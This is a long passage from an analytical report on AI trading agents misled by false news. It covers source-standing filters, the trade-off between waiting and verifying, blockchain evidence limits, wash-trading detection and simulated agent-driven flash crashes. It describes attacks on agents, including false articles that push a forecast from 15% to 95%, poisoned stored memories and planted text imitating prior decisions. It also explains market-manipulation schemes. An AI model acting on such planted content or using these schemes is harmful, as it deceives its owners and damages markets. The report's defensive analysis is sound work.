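Louck and colleagues suggest checking whether a publisher has "standing", meaning that it is entitled to make claims about a subject. A publisher has standing to describe its own package but not a rival's. A filter based on this rule stopped 130 of 131 otherwise successful attacks and interfered with none of 348 honest choices.

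A trading agent could use a similar rule for routine news, for example by accepting news of a resignation only from the company concerned. But the rule would work badly for allegations of fraud. It would block reports from journalists and whistleblowers, who often reveal what a company is hiding, and it would let a company lie about itself.

Wang and Saxena propose that agents act only on claims that the company has signed or filed. They say this would require infrastructure that nobody has yet. That is a fair point about news posts, but an agent can already look up filings. The bigger drawback is that the agent would ignore every genuine story until the company confirmed it.

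### Finding someone who would know

An agent can also trace a story back to the first outlet that published it, so that it doesn't count copies as separate evidence. The search may take seconds or minutes, and it can fail completely. For example, nobody has publicly established where the false tariff headline of April 2025 began.

One confirmation from a source that could know about the event without having read the report is more useful than ten articles that repeat the original post. For an arrest, that source might be a court or the police. For an explosion at the White House, it might be another reporter in the building.

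An answer came 16 minutes after the damaging headline in the Emulex case and 22 minutes after the first known post in the tariff case. But the Emulex release had been public for 43 minutes before the headline, so someone who saw it early and called the company could have learned the truth before the crash.

Waiting for a second source also means missing some scoops, because there may be only one witness or the police may refuse to comment. Researchers have little direct evidence of how well this check would protect a trading agent. Wang and Saxena recommend it but didn't test it in their attack study. In their companion study's simulated market, a false headline still caused a crash in 88% of runs when the check failed for half of the 400 agents.

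### What waiting costs

Suppose that trading immediately on a report earns 2% if the report is true and loses 3% if it is false. If p is the probability that it is true, the expected return is:

2p − 3(1 − p) = 5p − 3

This is positive only when p is above 60%. Now suppose the agent can wait for a check that is always right, but by the time it finishes, only 0.8% of the 2% gain is left. The agent then earns 0.8% if the report is true and doesn't trade if it is false, so the expected return from waiting is 0.8p. Trading immediately is better only when:

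5p − 3 > 0.8p, or p > 3/4.2 = 71%

At 65% confidence, for example, the agent should expect to make 0.25% by trading immediately and 0.52% by waiting. At 75%, it should expect to make 0.75% by trading immediately and 0.60% by waiting.

If g is the percentage gain still available after the check, waiting is better when p is below 3/(5 − g). The table shows how this threshold changes with the length of the check if the remaining gain halves every minute or every hour.

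| Length of check | Wait below this confidence if half the gain goes every minute | If half goes every hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 99% | Over 99% |
| 30 seconds | 84% | Over 99% |
| 80 seconds | 71% | 99% |
| 4 minutes | 62% | 97% |
| 20 minutes | 60% | 88% |

When the threshold is close to 60%, almost no profit is left by the time the check finishes, so waiting has nearly the same result as not trading.

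Real checks are also sometimes wrong. If 90% of true reports and 10% of false ones pass the 80-second check, the expected return from waiting is about 1.02p − 0.3. The agent should then wait only if its confidence is between 29% and 68%, ignore the report if it is lower, and trade at once if it is higher.

There is little evidence about which column of the table is more realistic. Wang and Saxena state that the advantage of having read the news disappears within "seconds to minutes", but they didn't measure this. The S&P 500 took three minutes to fall after the Associated Press hack, and Emulex fell for 16 minutes. Both reports were unusually dramatic and easy to understand, so prices may react more slowly to a long article about a small company's accounts.

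Even in the fastest markets, a one-second search for a filing is almost always worth doing. It would add little to the four minutes that TradingAgents takes to make a decision. Waiting 20 minutes for a company to answer makes more sense for someone who plans to hold a share for years than for someone trying to profit from a headline.

An attacker could exploit the calculation because it depends on the agent's confidence in the report. In the experiment on the cryptocurrency company Tether, five false articles raised an AI forecast from 15% to 95%. An agent that skipped checks above 71% would have skipped them here, even though the articles were false. It would be safer to base the starting probability on how often similar reports from similar sources have proved true, and to require stronger evidence for larger trades.

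### Judging a defence by what it blocks

A filter that blocks all news will stop every false report but also keep the agent from seeing any true ones. A useful test therefore has to measure both the attack success rate with the defence in place and the false-positive rate, the share of genuine reports or normal decisions that the defence wrongly blocks.

Suppose an agent reads 1,000 true reports and invests $1,000 each time it acts on a report. As before, it makes 2% if the report is true and loses 3% if it is false. Filter A blocks 90% of false reports and 20% of true ones. Filter B blocks 70% of false reports and 2% of true ones. The table shows the agent's total profit if it acts on every report that gets through.

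| | 20 false reports | 200 false reports |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | $19,400 | $14,000 |
| Filter A | $15,940 | $15,400 |
| Filter B | $19,420 | $17,800 |

Filter A catches more false reports, but when they are rare, the agent would do better with no filter. Filter B helps whether false reports are rare or common, although it adds only $20 when they are rare. Someone who knew only how many attacks each filter stopped would choose A.

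Wang and Saxena recommend comparing defences at the same false-positive rate, which is the share of genuine news a defence blocks. For a defence with an adjustable setting, they would plot how this rate and the share of attacks stopped change as the setting becomes stricter. One defence might stop more attacks than another when both block 5% of genuine news, but fewer when both block 1%.

Without a defence, their test agent changed 61.7% of its decisions and had a false-positive rate of 0%. Their star team, in which one agent combines several analysts' reports, changed 9.5% of its decisions and had a false-positive rate close to 0%. They argue that a filter would be no improvement if it had to block at least 20% of genuine news to match the star team's success rate.

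However, these two results come from different tests. In the star team's test, which used fewer stocks and ignored changes in order size, a single agent changed 75% of its decisions. The false-positive rates are also based on ordinary news, so a defence with a low rate could still block every genuine report of an arrest. A better test would include true stories as dramatic as the false ones.

### What published trading agents check

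In their companion study, Wang and Saxena looked for source checks in 15 academic trading systems. They started with 127 papers from 2023 to 2026 and kept those that described an agent in enough detail and in which the agent made at least some decisions by itself. Two reviewers rated each system separately and agreed on 93% of ratings.

The reviewers looked for four ways to protect an agent from bad information:

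- recording where each item came from and when
- requiring at least two independent sources before a trade
- combining several analyses, for example by voting
- limiting the agent to selected or simulated information

None of the 15 papers described either of the first two. Seven, including those on FinMem and FinAgent, described none of the four. Six others described combining several analyses, which can reduce the influence of one bad report but doesn't show whether that report is true. The remaining two used selected or simulated information.

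A system may have a check that its paper doesn't describe, so Wang and Saxena also examined the code for the seven systems whose developers had released it. They had Claude Sonnet 5.5 review each release three times and settled disagreements between the runs with a separate reading of the code. FinMem and FinAgent had some protection that their papers didn't mention, but no release earned full marks for checking sources.

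Using an AI reviewer is a reason for some caution. An AI's ratings of five of the papers differed from Wang and Saxena's own ratings 53% of the time. The code review had more safeguards, including an automatic search for important functions, and its three runs agreed on 89% of ratings.

The code also shows how a false report could have a lasting effect. Four of the systems, including TradingAgents, save notes or documents and later reuse them without checking what they contain. If an agent saved a false report of an arrest, it could read its own note a week later and treat it as fact. In TradingAgents, planted text could also imitate the record of an earlier decision.

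None of the seven releases can send an order to a broker. Anyone who wants to trade with one has to write that code, and would also have to add the missing source checks.

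## What can blockchain records confirm, and what can they not?

Anyone can read the payments on a public blockchain, so an AI agent that reads about a $50 million theft from a crypto exchange can check for itself within minutes whether that much money has left the exchange's address. But the record rarely shows who controls an address, why the money moved or how much anyone owes.

### What a blockchain stores

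A public blockchain is a ledger that many independent computers copy and update together. Ethereum's ledger contains balances, transactions and smart contracts, which are programs that can hold money and run when someone sends them a transaction. Most tokens are smart contracts that record how many each address owns. When tokens move, the contract updates this record and adds an entry called a transfer event to a public log.

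Each transaction includes a digital signature made with the sender's private key. The network's computers group transactions into blocks, and each block contains a short code, called a hash, computed from the block before it. If someone altered a year-old payment in one copy of the ledger, that block's hash would no longer match the one stored in the next block, and the other computers would reject the copy. To replace the whole history, an attacker would need to control a large share of the resources that the network uses to agree on new blocks. On Ethereum, these resources are deposits of ether, which the attacker would risk losing.

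The newest blocks are less secure because a blockchain's computers can briefly have different records of which block came next. Ethereum normally treats a block as final after about 13 minutes. Even then, the people who run a blockchain can agree to override a final block. Gnosis Chain, a smaller blockchain, changed its software to recover $9 million lost in a hack, according to DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg*.

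The computers that run a blockchain check only that a transaction follows the ledger's rules. Anyone could create a token called Official Walmart Coin, and the record of it would be as permanent as the record of a genuine token.

### Checking a claim step by step

Take a post that says the founders of a token called Acorn "dumped" their holdings this morning. An agent could check it as follows:

1. Restate the claim as an event at a known address and time, for example that a particular address sold at least 2 million Acorn tokens between 8:00 and 9:00.
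2. Get the token's contract address from its issuer, not from a search for its name.
3. Read the record from two data providers.
4. Wait until the transaction is final.
5. Write down what remains unproven, such as whether the founders control the address.

Restating the claim lets the agent check whether it is true or false. If the post gives no address and the agent can't find one elsewhere, it can't check the claim and shouldn't treat the post as confirmed.

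The contract address matters because token names aren't unique. Dau, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Address Poisoning on Ethereum*, found 55,064 fake tokens that imitated 100 of the largest genuine ones, including 13,196 that imitated USDT, Tether's dollar-based cryptocurrency. The researchers counted a token as fake if it had the same symbol as a genuine token but a different address, or if it had a near-identical symbol and its contract's code was unpublished or faulty. Some honest projects may have chosen a symbol that was already in use, so the count could be slightly too high.

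Most agents get blockchain data from a company such as Etherscan instead of keeping their own copy, and that data could be late or incomplete. Payments that smart contracts make while running are especially easy to miss, because Ethereum doesn't list them as separate transactions and the provider has to reconstruct them. Dau and colleagues collected 1.4 billion ordinary transactions and 640 million of these internal ones. An agent that read only the ordinary list would have missed almost a third of the total, possibly including a theft from a smart contract. Comparing the data with a second provider's can reveal such a gap, unless both get their data from the same source.

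A correct record also does not help an agent whose stored context has been corrupted by an attacker. Patlan, Sheng and colleagues (2025) found in *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories* that protective instructions in the prompt were not enough to prevent the resulting harm.

### Six claims

The table applies the check to six common kinds of crypto news.

| Claim | What the blockchain can confirm | What it leaves open |
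|---|---|---|
| An exchange was drained | A large sum left the exchange's known addresses | Whether a thief, the exchange or its customers moved it |
| The founders sold | An address sold tokens through a smart contract | Whether the founders own it, and whether they sold elsewhere |
| Tokens were destroyed | The total supply fell | Whether the issuer can create more |
| Trading volume surged | Trades took place at certain prices | Whether the buyers and sellers were different people |
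| A stablecoin is fully backed | How many coins exist | What the issuer holds in banks |
| A retailer adopted a coin | Almost nothing | Whether the retailer agreed to it |

An agent can largely check claims about drained exchanges, founders' sales and destroyed tokens if it knows who owns the addresses involved. Destroyed tokens are the easiest to check, because the contract usually records the total supply and its code shows whether anyone can create more. But even a true claim may matter less than it sounds. If an issuer destroys 10 million tokens it never put on the market, the number available to buy stays the same.

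The Walmart litecoin hoax claimed that the retailer would accept litecoin. Blockchain records can't confirm a claim like this because it depends on an agreement made outside the blockchain. Even a payment to the retailer's address wouldn't prove it, since anyone can send money there.

### Who owns an address?

Blockchain addresses don't come with names. Some exchanges publish their addresses, and an owner can prove control of an address by signing a message with its key. For most other addresses, agents depend on analysts who group addresses that seem to share an owner and then try to identify that owner.

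The most common way to group bitcoin addresses by owner is to find payments that draw on several addresses at once, since the payer normally needs the key to each. If addresses A and B fund one payment, and B and C fund another, this method assigns all three to one owner. A single mistake can therefore join two large groups, for example when a privacy service combines several people's payments into one transaction.

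*How Reliable Is the Multi-Input Heuristic for Bitcoin Address Clustering* (Müller, Elsner and colleagues, 2026) tested this method on addresses that European crypto companies had to report by law. Among the reported addresses, the method never grouped addresses from different companies, and it found 71% of the pairs that belonged together. The results were much worse when the researchers examined everything in each group. Precision (how much of a group really belongs together) was 0.36, and recall (how much of a company's activity the method finds) was 0.44.

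The true precision would be higher if some unreported addresses in the groups also belonged to the companies. But the good result for reported addresses came mainly from one large company, and the method failed almost completely for some others.

Commercial services make fewer false matches but can still miss a lot. *Ghost Clusters* (Lubbertsen, van Eeten and van Wegberg, 2025) compared labels from Chainalysis, the market leader, with records police had seized from three criminal services. Fewer than 0.5% of the labels were false positives, but they captured between 24.54% and 94.85% of what the records contained. An agent can therefore put considerable trust in a label from such a service but can infer very little from a missing one. For example, if the founders' labelled wallets are inactive, the founders may still have sold from unlabelled ones.

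American courts have accepted this kind of evidence. In the trial over Bitcoin Fog, a service for hiding the source of payments, a review by one confidential witness, a cooperating defendant, put Chainalysis's accuracy at 99.9146%, according to Money Laundering News. In September 2026 an appeals court upheld the operator's conviction and found the forensic evidence sufficiently reliable, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction*. The 99.9146% figure measures whether grouped addresses belonged in their groups, so it doesn't conflict with the low coverage in *Ghost Clusters*.

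Different methods can also produce different statistics from the same payments. *Resurrecting Address Clustering in Bitcoin* (2021) measured how much money had gone from 15 illegal online markets to exchanges. An improved method of grouping addresses raised the total by 13.8%, from 823,839 to 937,330 bitcoins.

### Transfers staged for an audience

Anyone can send tokens to almost any address without the owner's consent. Strangers gave tokens to Lobstar Wilde, for example, which could have made the agent look like an early investor to someone who saw only its wallet. A celebrity's wallet can likewise contain a new coin that the celebrity never asked for.

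The log of transfers can even list someone as the sender of a transfer they didn't make. This happens in address poisoning, a scam in which someone creates an address that begins and ends like one the victim has paid before. The scammer then arranges a transfer that puts the lookalike address in the victim's payment history, hoping the victim will later copy it by mistake.

Dau and colleagues found about 56 million such transfers on Ethereum between November 2022 and May 2025. They identified 4,209 mistaken payments worth about $166 million, over 40% of which came from a single payment of about $70 million. In that payment, the wrong address had the same first four and last six characters as the right one, so an agent should compare whole addresses before it pays.

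Of the poisoning transfers that used fake tokens, 99.7% listed the targeted address as the sender, although somebody else had started nearly all of them. Scammers can do something similar with genuine tokens by transferring zero tokens. *There Will Be Spam* (2026) explains that this changes nobody's balance but still produces a transfer event. An agent watching a founder's wallet could therefore wrongly report that the founder was moving tokens. To avoid this, it should check the contract address, the amount and who signed the transaction.

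Those checks don't help when the transfer is real but misleading. For example, a trader with many imitators could publicly buy a coin while selling a larger amount from a wallet nobody has connected to them. The agent could confirm the purchase but would be wrong to conclude that the trader expected the coin to rise. There appears to be no reliable count of how often this happens.

### Thirty wallets, one trader

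In 2024 the FBI commissioned a token called NexFundAI to catch firms that sell fake trading volume. One of them, CLS Global, agreed to trade it for $4,000 a month. The firm planned to use 30 wallets to produce $32,000 of volume a day, or about $960,000 a month. That is $240 of apparent trading for every dollar of its fee. CLS Global later pleaded guilty.

Ng (2024), in *Outsourced Cryptocurrency Wash Trading*, reconstructed CLS Global's 740 trades from public records and measured how one-sided they were:

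imbalance = |purchases − sales| / (purchases + sales)

A wallet that only buys has an imbalance of 100%, and one that buys and sells equal amounts has an imbalance of 0%. Ng examined the 30 wallets separately and found an average imbalance of 20.11%. Together, they bought about 469.2 billion tokens and sold about 469.8 billion, for a combined imbalance of only 0.068%. Some wallets mostly bought while others mostly sold, which made them look more like separate investors.

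The timing of the trades shows the same pattern. Within a day, the wallets as a group bought enough to replace 98.86% of the tokens they sold. The figure falls to 16.93% if only purchases by the wallet that made the sale are counted. A program that checked each of these Sybil wallets (multiple wallets controlled by one party) separately would have missed most of the coordination.

Ng knew which wallets to combine because the authorities had identified them. A trading agent usually has to rely on clues, such as whether the wallets got their money from the same place. Imagine a token with $5 million of trading in a day, 80% of it among wallets that one address had funded:

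$5 million × 80% = $4 million

$5 million − $4 million = $1 million

If one party controls those wallets, at most $1 million of the volume may be genuine. It could be much less, because the same party might control other wallets with no visible link to these. An agent that limits its orders to 1% of daily volume to avoid moving the price should then buy no more than $10,000 worth of the token, instead of $50,000.

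The calculation depends on why the wallets share a source of funds. If the source is an exchange, which can send money to thousands of unrelated customers from one address, the $4 million might be genuine. An agent should check whether the address belongs to an exchange or other public service. Dau and colleagues compiled a list of nearly 40,000 such addresses.

A manipulator can also hide a common source by using a mixer such as Tornado Cash, which pools equal deposits so that outsiders can't match them with withdrawals. Other patterns may still connect the wallets. Dau and colleagues found that scammers' addresses often reused the same fee settings or unusual payment amounts, although such a match could also come from two unrelated people using the same software.

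### Why estimates of wash trading differ

Many crypto trades take place inside centralised exchanges, companies that record trades in their own databases. Outsiders can't see who made each trade, so they look for unusual patterns in the trading data. One common test uses Benford's law, under which about 30% of the numbers in many natural data sets begin with 1 and fewer than 5% begin with 9. A long list of invented trades may not follow this pattern.

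*Crypto Wash Trading* (2021) applied statistical tests to the trades that exchanges reported. Unregulated exchanges in its upper tier failed 20.6% of the tests on average, and those in its lower tier failed 61.8%. Ng reports the study's separate estimate that, on average, more than 70% of the volume on unregulated exchanges was fake. According to the study, such estimates aren't a gold standard, because honest traders may behave differently on different exchanges.

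Leaked records from Mt. Gox, a collapsed bitcoin exchange, provide a rare way to check tests for wash trading. Ng reports that Aloosh and Li found more than 115,000 trades in the records in which the same person was both buyer and seller. Benford's law and several other tests correctly pointed to periods of wash trading, but tests based on the number of very large trades could be misleading. Even a good test can identify only a suspicious period or exchange. *Detecting unusual trading patterns on cryptocurrency exchanges by means of complexity measures* (2026) notes that finding individual wash trades would require information about accounts or orders.

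Public blockchains provide some of that information, but estimates still differ. Three studies of the prediction market Polymarket used different rules.

*The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market* (2026) used the strictest rule, flagging a trade only if one account was on both sides or two accounts quickly reversed a trade between them. The rule produces few false accusations but misses any scheme that passes tokens among three or more accounts.

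*The Favorite-Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (2026) excluded purchases by wallets that traded mostly with very few others. It scored each wallet by squaring each partner's share of the wallet's trading and adding the results. A wallet that split its trading equally between two partners would score 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5, which was enough to exclude it. A newcomer who had made only one trade would score 1, so the rule probably excluded many honest people. This would help explain why it flagged 17.7% of wallets but only 3.9% of the money spent on purchases.

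*Whether Is Not When* (2026) used a network method from Sirolly and colleagues. Each account starts with a score, x⁰, which is the share of its trading in markets where it closed its position. The program then repeatedly updates all the scores:

x ← ½ (x⁰ + Bx)

Bx is the average score of the account's trading partners, weighted by how much the account traded with each. For example, an account that starts at 0.9 moves to 0.85 if its partners average 0.8, and to 0.5 if they average 0.1. The method flags trades between two accounts with high scores. It can find a large group of colluding wallets, but it might also flag honest short-term traders who often trade with each other.

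| Study | What it flagged | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market* | Self-trades and quick reversals | Median of 0.97% across 600 markets |
| *The Favorite-Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* | Purchases by wallets with few trading partners | 3.9% of money spent |
| *Whether Is Not When* | Trades within a suspicious network | 13.8% of shares traded |

These results are compatible because the studies covered different sets of markets, and one reports a typical market while the others report totals. Measuring trading in shares can also give a very different result from measuring it in money, because a manipulator can trade a million shares at one cent for the same money as 10,000 shares at a dollar.

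Incentives to fake volume also vary between markets. *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market* points out that high volume can improve a crypto exchange's ranking or help a token get listed, which matters less for a bet on Polymarket. A high estimate of fake trading in one kind of market is therefore no reason to assume the same share in another.

The risk of false accusations can be large. *Efficient Densest Flow Queries in Transaction Flow Networks (Complete Version)* (2026) examined wash trading in NFTs, which are unique digital items on a blockchain. Only 55.61% of the suspects an older program found were known fraudsters. A newer program focused on the accounts with the heaviest flows between them and raised this to 98.98%. That figure doesn't show how many fraudsters the program missed, and the known cases may have been unusually easy to recognise.

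*A Midsummer Meme's Dream*, a study of meme coins, found strong evidence for only 31.07% of suspected wash-trading events after closer checks. But 74.8% of the suspected coins had at least one event with strong evidence. The study's first screening was therefore much better at identifying suspicious coins than individual wash trades.

Detection rules can also undercount wash trading. *Detecting and Quantifying Wash Trading on Decentralized Cryptocurrency Exchanges* (2021) searched two early exchanges, IDEX and EtherDelta, for accounts whose trades cancelled out. It found over $159 million of wash trading, which it describes as a lower bound. An agent could estimate wash trading with both a strict rule and a broad one, and trade only if it would make the same decision with either estimate.

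### Sales inside an exchange

Public blockchain records can't always show whether founders have sold their tokens. In October 2018 Hydrogen Technology Corporation hired a firm called Moonwalkers, at $9,000 a month, to trade its token, HYDRO. Hydrogen's chief executive soon told the firm to sell 200–400 million tokens a month. Moonwalkers used the company's account at Bittrex, a centralised exchange, where trades between customers aren't recorded on the blockchain.

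Over six months, the company's accounts bought 3.141 billion tokens and sold 3.618 billion. Their net sales were about 477 million tokens, or 7.1% of the total they traded, compared with 0.068% for CLS Global. The individual trades aren't public, so Ng took these totals from a defence expert's statement in the later criminal case.

An agent watching the blockchain at the time might have seen tokens arrive at Bittrex, but it couldn't have seen the sales. A deposit doesn't prove a sale, since the owner can leave the tokens in an exchange account or withdraw them later. The record is much clearer on a decentralised exchange, where the tokens and the payment change hands in one public transaction.

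### How a real price misled Mango Markets

Smart contracts can't look up prices outside their blockchain, so many depend on a price oracle, a service that supplies those prices. An oracle can accurately report a price that somebody has manipulated.

If a lending program lets people borrow up to half the value of their tokens, a borrower with 10 million tokens worth 10 cents each can borrow $500,000. If the borrower pushes the price to $1 for a few minutes, the limit rises to $5 million. When the price falls back, the borrower can keep the loan and abandon tokens worth only $1 million. The scheme is profitable if moving the price costs less than the $4 million difference.

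In October 2022, Avraham Eisenberg traded with himself to inflate the price of MNGO, the token of a crypto trading and lending program called Mango Markets. He used his position to borrow about $110 million from other users' deposits. An agent that checked a report of a surge in MNGO would have confirmed that the price had risen.

A jury convicted Eisenberg of fraud and market manipulation in 2024, but the judge overturned the verdict in 2025. He threw out the commodities convictions because prosecutors had brought those charges in the wrong district. He also acquitted Eisenberg of wire fraud, reasoning that Mango had no terms requiring users to repay what they borrowed and that its software had measured the collateral itself.

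Prosecutors appealed the wire fraud acquittal and filed their brief on 22 December 2025. According to DL News, they argue that Mango's user guide told borrowers to pay interest and keep enough collateral. No decision on the appeal appears to be public.

The ruling doesn't make it legal to manipulate a token's price. WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025) explains that the judge assessed trading on other platforms by its effect on the wider market rather than by Mango's own rules.

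A program can reduce the danger by using an average price. In the lending example, if the price is $1 for five minutes and 10 cents for the other 55 minutes of an hour, the average is:

(5 × $1 + 55 × $0.10) / 60 = $0.175

The borrowing limit would then be $875,000, less than the $1 million the tokens are really worth, so the borrower would lose money by abandoning them. But an average is slow to reflect a genuine crash. If the price had been $1 all hour and fell to 10 cents five minutes ago, the average would still be 92.5 cents, and the program would lend up to $4.6 million against tokens worth $1 million. A trading agent that used this average to value its holdings would overvalue them in the same way.

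Comparing prices from several exchanges is less useful for a token that hardly anyone trades, because pushing up the price everywhere may be cheap.

### Reserves without debts

Some exchanges publish a "proof of reserves" showing that they control addresses containing a certain amount of cryptocurrency. This doesn't show how much they owe. An exchange with $1 billion in its wallets is $200 million short if it owes its customers $1.2 billion. It could also have borrowed some of the coins for the day of the check.

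When the exchange FTX collapsed in 2022, it owed customers billions of dollars that it couldn't repay, and a list of its wallets wouldn't have shown those debts. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, received a 25-year prison sentence for fraud and lost an appeal in June 2026 (Cohen, 2026, *Sam Bankman-Fried loses bid to overturn crypto fraud conviction*).

An exchange can provide better evidence by also publishing a code computed from all its customers' balances. Each customer can then check that the total includes their own deposit. The method depends on enough customers doing so. For example, if an exchange leaves out 20 large accounts and each owner has a 5% chance of checking, the chance that nobody notices is:

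0.95²⁰ = 36%

The total would also leave out money that the exchange had borrowed from banks or other companies.

A stablecoin is a cryptocurrency designed to keep a fixed value. Anyone can count on the blockchain how many coins exist, so the issuer's main debt is public, but the dollars or government bonds that back the coins are usually in bank and custody accounts that the blockchain doesn't record. In March 2023, the stablecoin USDC fell below 90 cents after its issuer, Circle, disclosed that $3.3 billion of the reserves was at Silicon Valley Bank, which had just failed. An agent couldn't have learned from the blockchain where those reserves were held.

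To check whether a dollar stablecoin is fully backed, an agent needs an accountant's report and the number of coins on every blockchain where the issuer has created them. Even then, it can confirm the backing only for the date of the report. Stablecoins backed entirely by other cryptocurrencies are easier to check, because both the coins and their backing are on a blockchain, but the backing can quickly lose value.

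### Why most stock-market claims are different

When someone buys ordinary Apple shares, brokers and clearing companies update private records. The public can see the price and size of the trade but not who made it. American companies' directors and senior managers have to report their trades in official filings, but most other investors can remain anonymous. The events that usually move share prices, such as a resignation or a fall in sales, don't happen on a blockchain.

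Some companies now issue tokenised shares, tokens that represent a share or follow its price. An agent can check the blockchain to see how many tokens exist and when they changed hands. But if 10,000 tokens are supposed to represent 10,000 shares, the agent still has to trust whoever says the shares are in custody. Less commonly, a company uses the blockchain as its official shareholder register. The record can then establish who legally owns a share, provided that the addresses are correctly matched to people.

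The rights attached to a token also depend on a legal contract. In 2025 Robinhood gave some European customers tokens linked to OpenAI, and OpenAI said these were not equity in the company. The blockchain could confirm that a customer had received a token, but not whether the token gave them any rights to OpenAI's shares.

Tokenised shares can also trade at night and at weekends, when the main stock exchanges are closed and fewer people are trading, so a false report could move a token's price more easily. An agent that took this movement as confirmation of the report would repeat the Walter Bloomberg account's mistake with the tariff headline.

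## What limits the damage when many agents act on the same false report?

Ordinary software around an AI agent can limit the damage even when the model treats a false report as true. It can cap how much the agent trades on unconfirmed news and freeze the agent's orders when a price falls unusually fast. In a market simulation by Wang and Saxena, a freeze combined with limits on losses and positions stopped hundreds of deceived agents from causing a crash. In the same simulation, stop-loss orders, which many investors use for protection, produced the worst collapses.

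### When nobody is left to buy

Suppose 100 agents each hold 100 shares in a company, with enough cash to buy 100 more, when a worrying report appears. If 55 agents sell and 45 buy, the rest of the market has to absorb only 1,000 shares. If all 100 sell, it has to absorb 10,000. The 45 agents that would have steadied the price are now pushing it down, and the price has to fall until somebody else considers the shares cheap.

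Agents can all act on the same false report without communicating or copying each other if they read the same news and react the same way. Of the 15 academic designs that Wang and Saxena reviewed, 14 take news as an input, and the papers describing 12 of them used a model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family.

Good evidence suggests that language models make similar mistakes. Wang and Saxena cite a comparison of more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models made more similar errors, even when different companies had built them. In another study they cite, ten AI forecasters in a prediction market were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent ones. Under the earlier formula for partly dependent sources, that implies a correlation of about 0.68 between their errors.

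In the experiments in *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025), AI traders relied more than people did on fundamentals, meaning what an asset should be worth, and didn't produce large bubbles. Their strategies also varied less than people's. Such traders should steady a market while their estimates of value are right, but if a false report changed those estimates, they could all buy or sell at once.

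Lee (2026) describes an experiment that tested whether AI agents herd, meaning that they ignore their own information and copy earlier trades. The agents herded less than people had in the original version of the experiment, although instructions to maximise profit could lead them to herd when herding was the best strategy. The experiment used the average response of four older models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3, which would hide differences between them. It also measured only copying, but a false headline gives every agent the same information, so agents that never copy could still all sell at once.

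The three models in Wang and Saxena's simulation, GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash, responded much more similarly to news than to prices. All three usually sold everything after a headline about an SEC investigation. Luna never traded on price falls alone, while DeepSeek sold in 89% of cases when the price had dropped 6% in five minutes and its shares were already worth 3% less than it had paid. Gemini bought after some falls and sold after others. Using models from several companies may therefore limit the damage more in an ordinary price fall than after a dramatic false report.

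### Inside the simulated market

The simulation covers one hour of trading in a share whose true value stays at $100. Each second, the price changes according to a simple rule:

price change = λ × (shares bought − shares sold) + random noise

λ is the price impact of one share. It starts at $0.0004 and can rise fivefold when the price becomes volatile, because real markets tend to become less liquid in a crisis. The market also contains value traders, who know the true value and buy 80 shares a second for every dollar that the price is below it.

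Each AI agent managed 300 shares, worth $30,000, and made a decision every four minutes, which is about how long TradingAgents takes. The agents decided at staggered times. Wang and Saxena had already asked each language model what it would do in a range of market situations, and the simulated agents bought, sold or held with the same probabilities, so the simulation didn't need to call a model for every decision. An agent that sold put its entire holding into one order, as the models had done.

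A false headline appeared after ten minutes and reached about 14 in 15 agents. The researchers defined a flash crash as a fall of at least 5% below the true value. The headline caused a flash crash in 2% of runs with 100 DeepSeek agents, 92% with 200, and every run with 300 or more. The results for the other two models were similar. With 400 agents, the price fell by about 9.6% on average and usually recovered within minutes. The agents' owners still lost 5.2% of their holdings, because the agents had sold many of the shares near the bottom.

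Speed mattered more than the number of shares. Between them, 400 agents hold 120,000 shares. When Wang and Saxena had an ordinary seller dispose of the same number over ten minutes, with no agents in the market, the price fell by only 2.6%. The value traders' rule shows why. The price settles where they buy as fast as others sell, so the gap in dollars is roughly the number of shares sold per second divided by 80:

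Ordinary seller: 120,000 / 600 seconds = 200 a second, and 200 / 80 = $2.50

400 agents: 112,000 / 240 seconds = 467 a second, and 467 / 80 = $5.83

The second figure is lower than the 9.6% in the simulation because it ignores the rise in λ. The agents' large orders probably also arrived in clumps, which would push the price down further for a few seconds at a time.

### Crashes without a false report

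Agents that sell when prices fall can make a crash worse even if nobody has lied to them. Wang and Saxena simulated a shock similar to the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when American shares lost nearly a trillion dollars within minutes and then largely recovered. When a simulated trader sold 220,000 shares in five minutes, the price fell by 9.2% with no agents, 17.3% with 400 DeepSeek agents and 23.7% with 800.

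This result depends heavily on the model. The fall was 10.8% with 400 Gemini agents but stayed at 9.2% with Luna agents. Luna's result also depended on its instructions. When the researchers gave the agents five investor personalities, including one that followed price trends, 400 Luna agents deepened the crash to 12.7%.

Faster agents did more harm. When 400 DeepSeek agents decided every minute instead of every four, the price fell by 35.9%, because they sold as the price was falling, before the value traders could absorb the earlier sales. A faster model helps an owner sell before everyone else, but if every owner has one, they could all lose more.

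### Why the exchange didn't stop trading

American exchanges pause trading in a share when its price moves too far too quickly, under a system called Limit Up-Limit Down. In the simulated version, the price had to stay within 5% of its average over the previous five minutes. If it stayed at either limit for 15 seconds, trading stopped for five minutes. The false headline never triggered a pause in 300 runs, half with 200 agents and half with 400.

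The agents sold over about four minutes, so the average fell along with the price. Suppose a price falls steadily from $100 to $92 in four minutes. The five-minute average then includes one minute at $100 and four minutes that average $96:

(1 × $100 + 4 × $96) / 5 = $96.80

The lower limit is 5% below that, or $91.96, so $92 is still allowed. If the price had dropped as far in ten seconds, the average would still have been close to $100, and the price would have hit a limit of about $95.

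The pause did help in the larger crash, where it started about twice per run and reduced the fall with 400 DeepSeek agents from 17.3% to 12.9%. That was still deeper than the 9.2% fall without agents. Exchanges let many smaller shares move 10% instead of 5% before trading pauses, so the pause could be even less useful for the shares that a false report can move most easily.

### Is 400 agents a realistic number?

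The simulated agents had much more money than real ones. Together, 400 of them held $12 million in one thinly traded stock. That is as much as the money in about 7,000 average agentic accounts at Robinhood, or nearly 5% of all the money in such accounts in October 2026.

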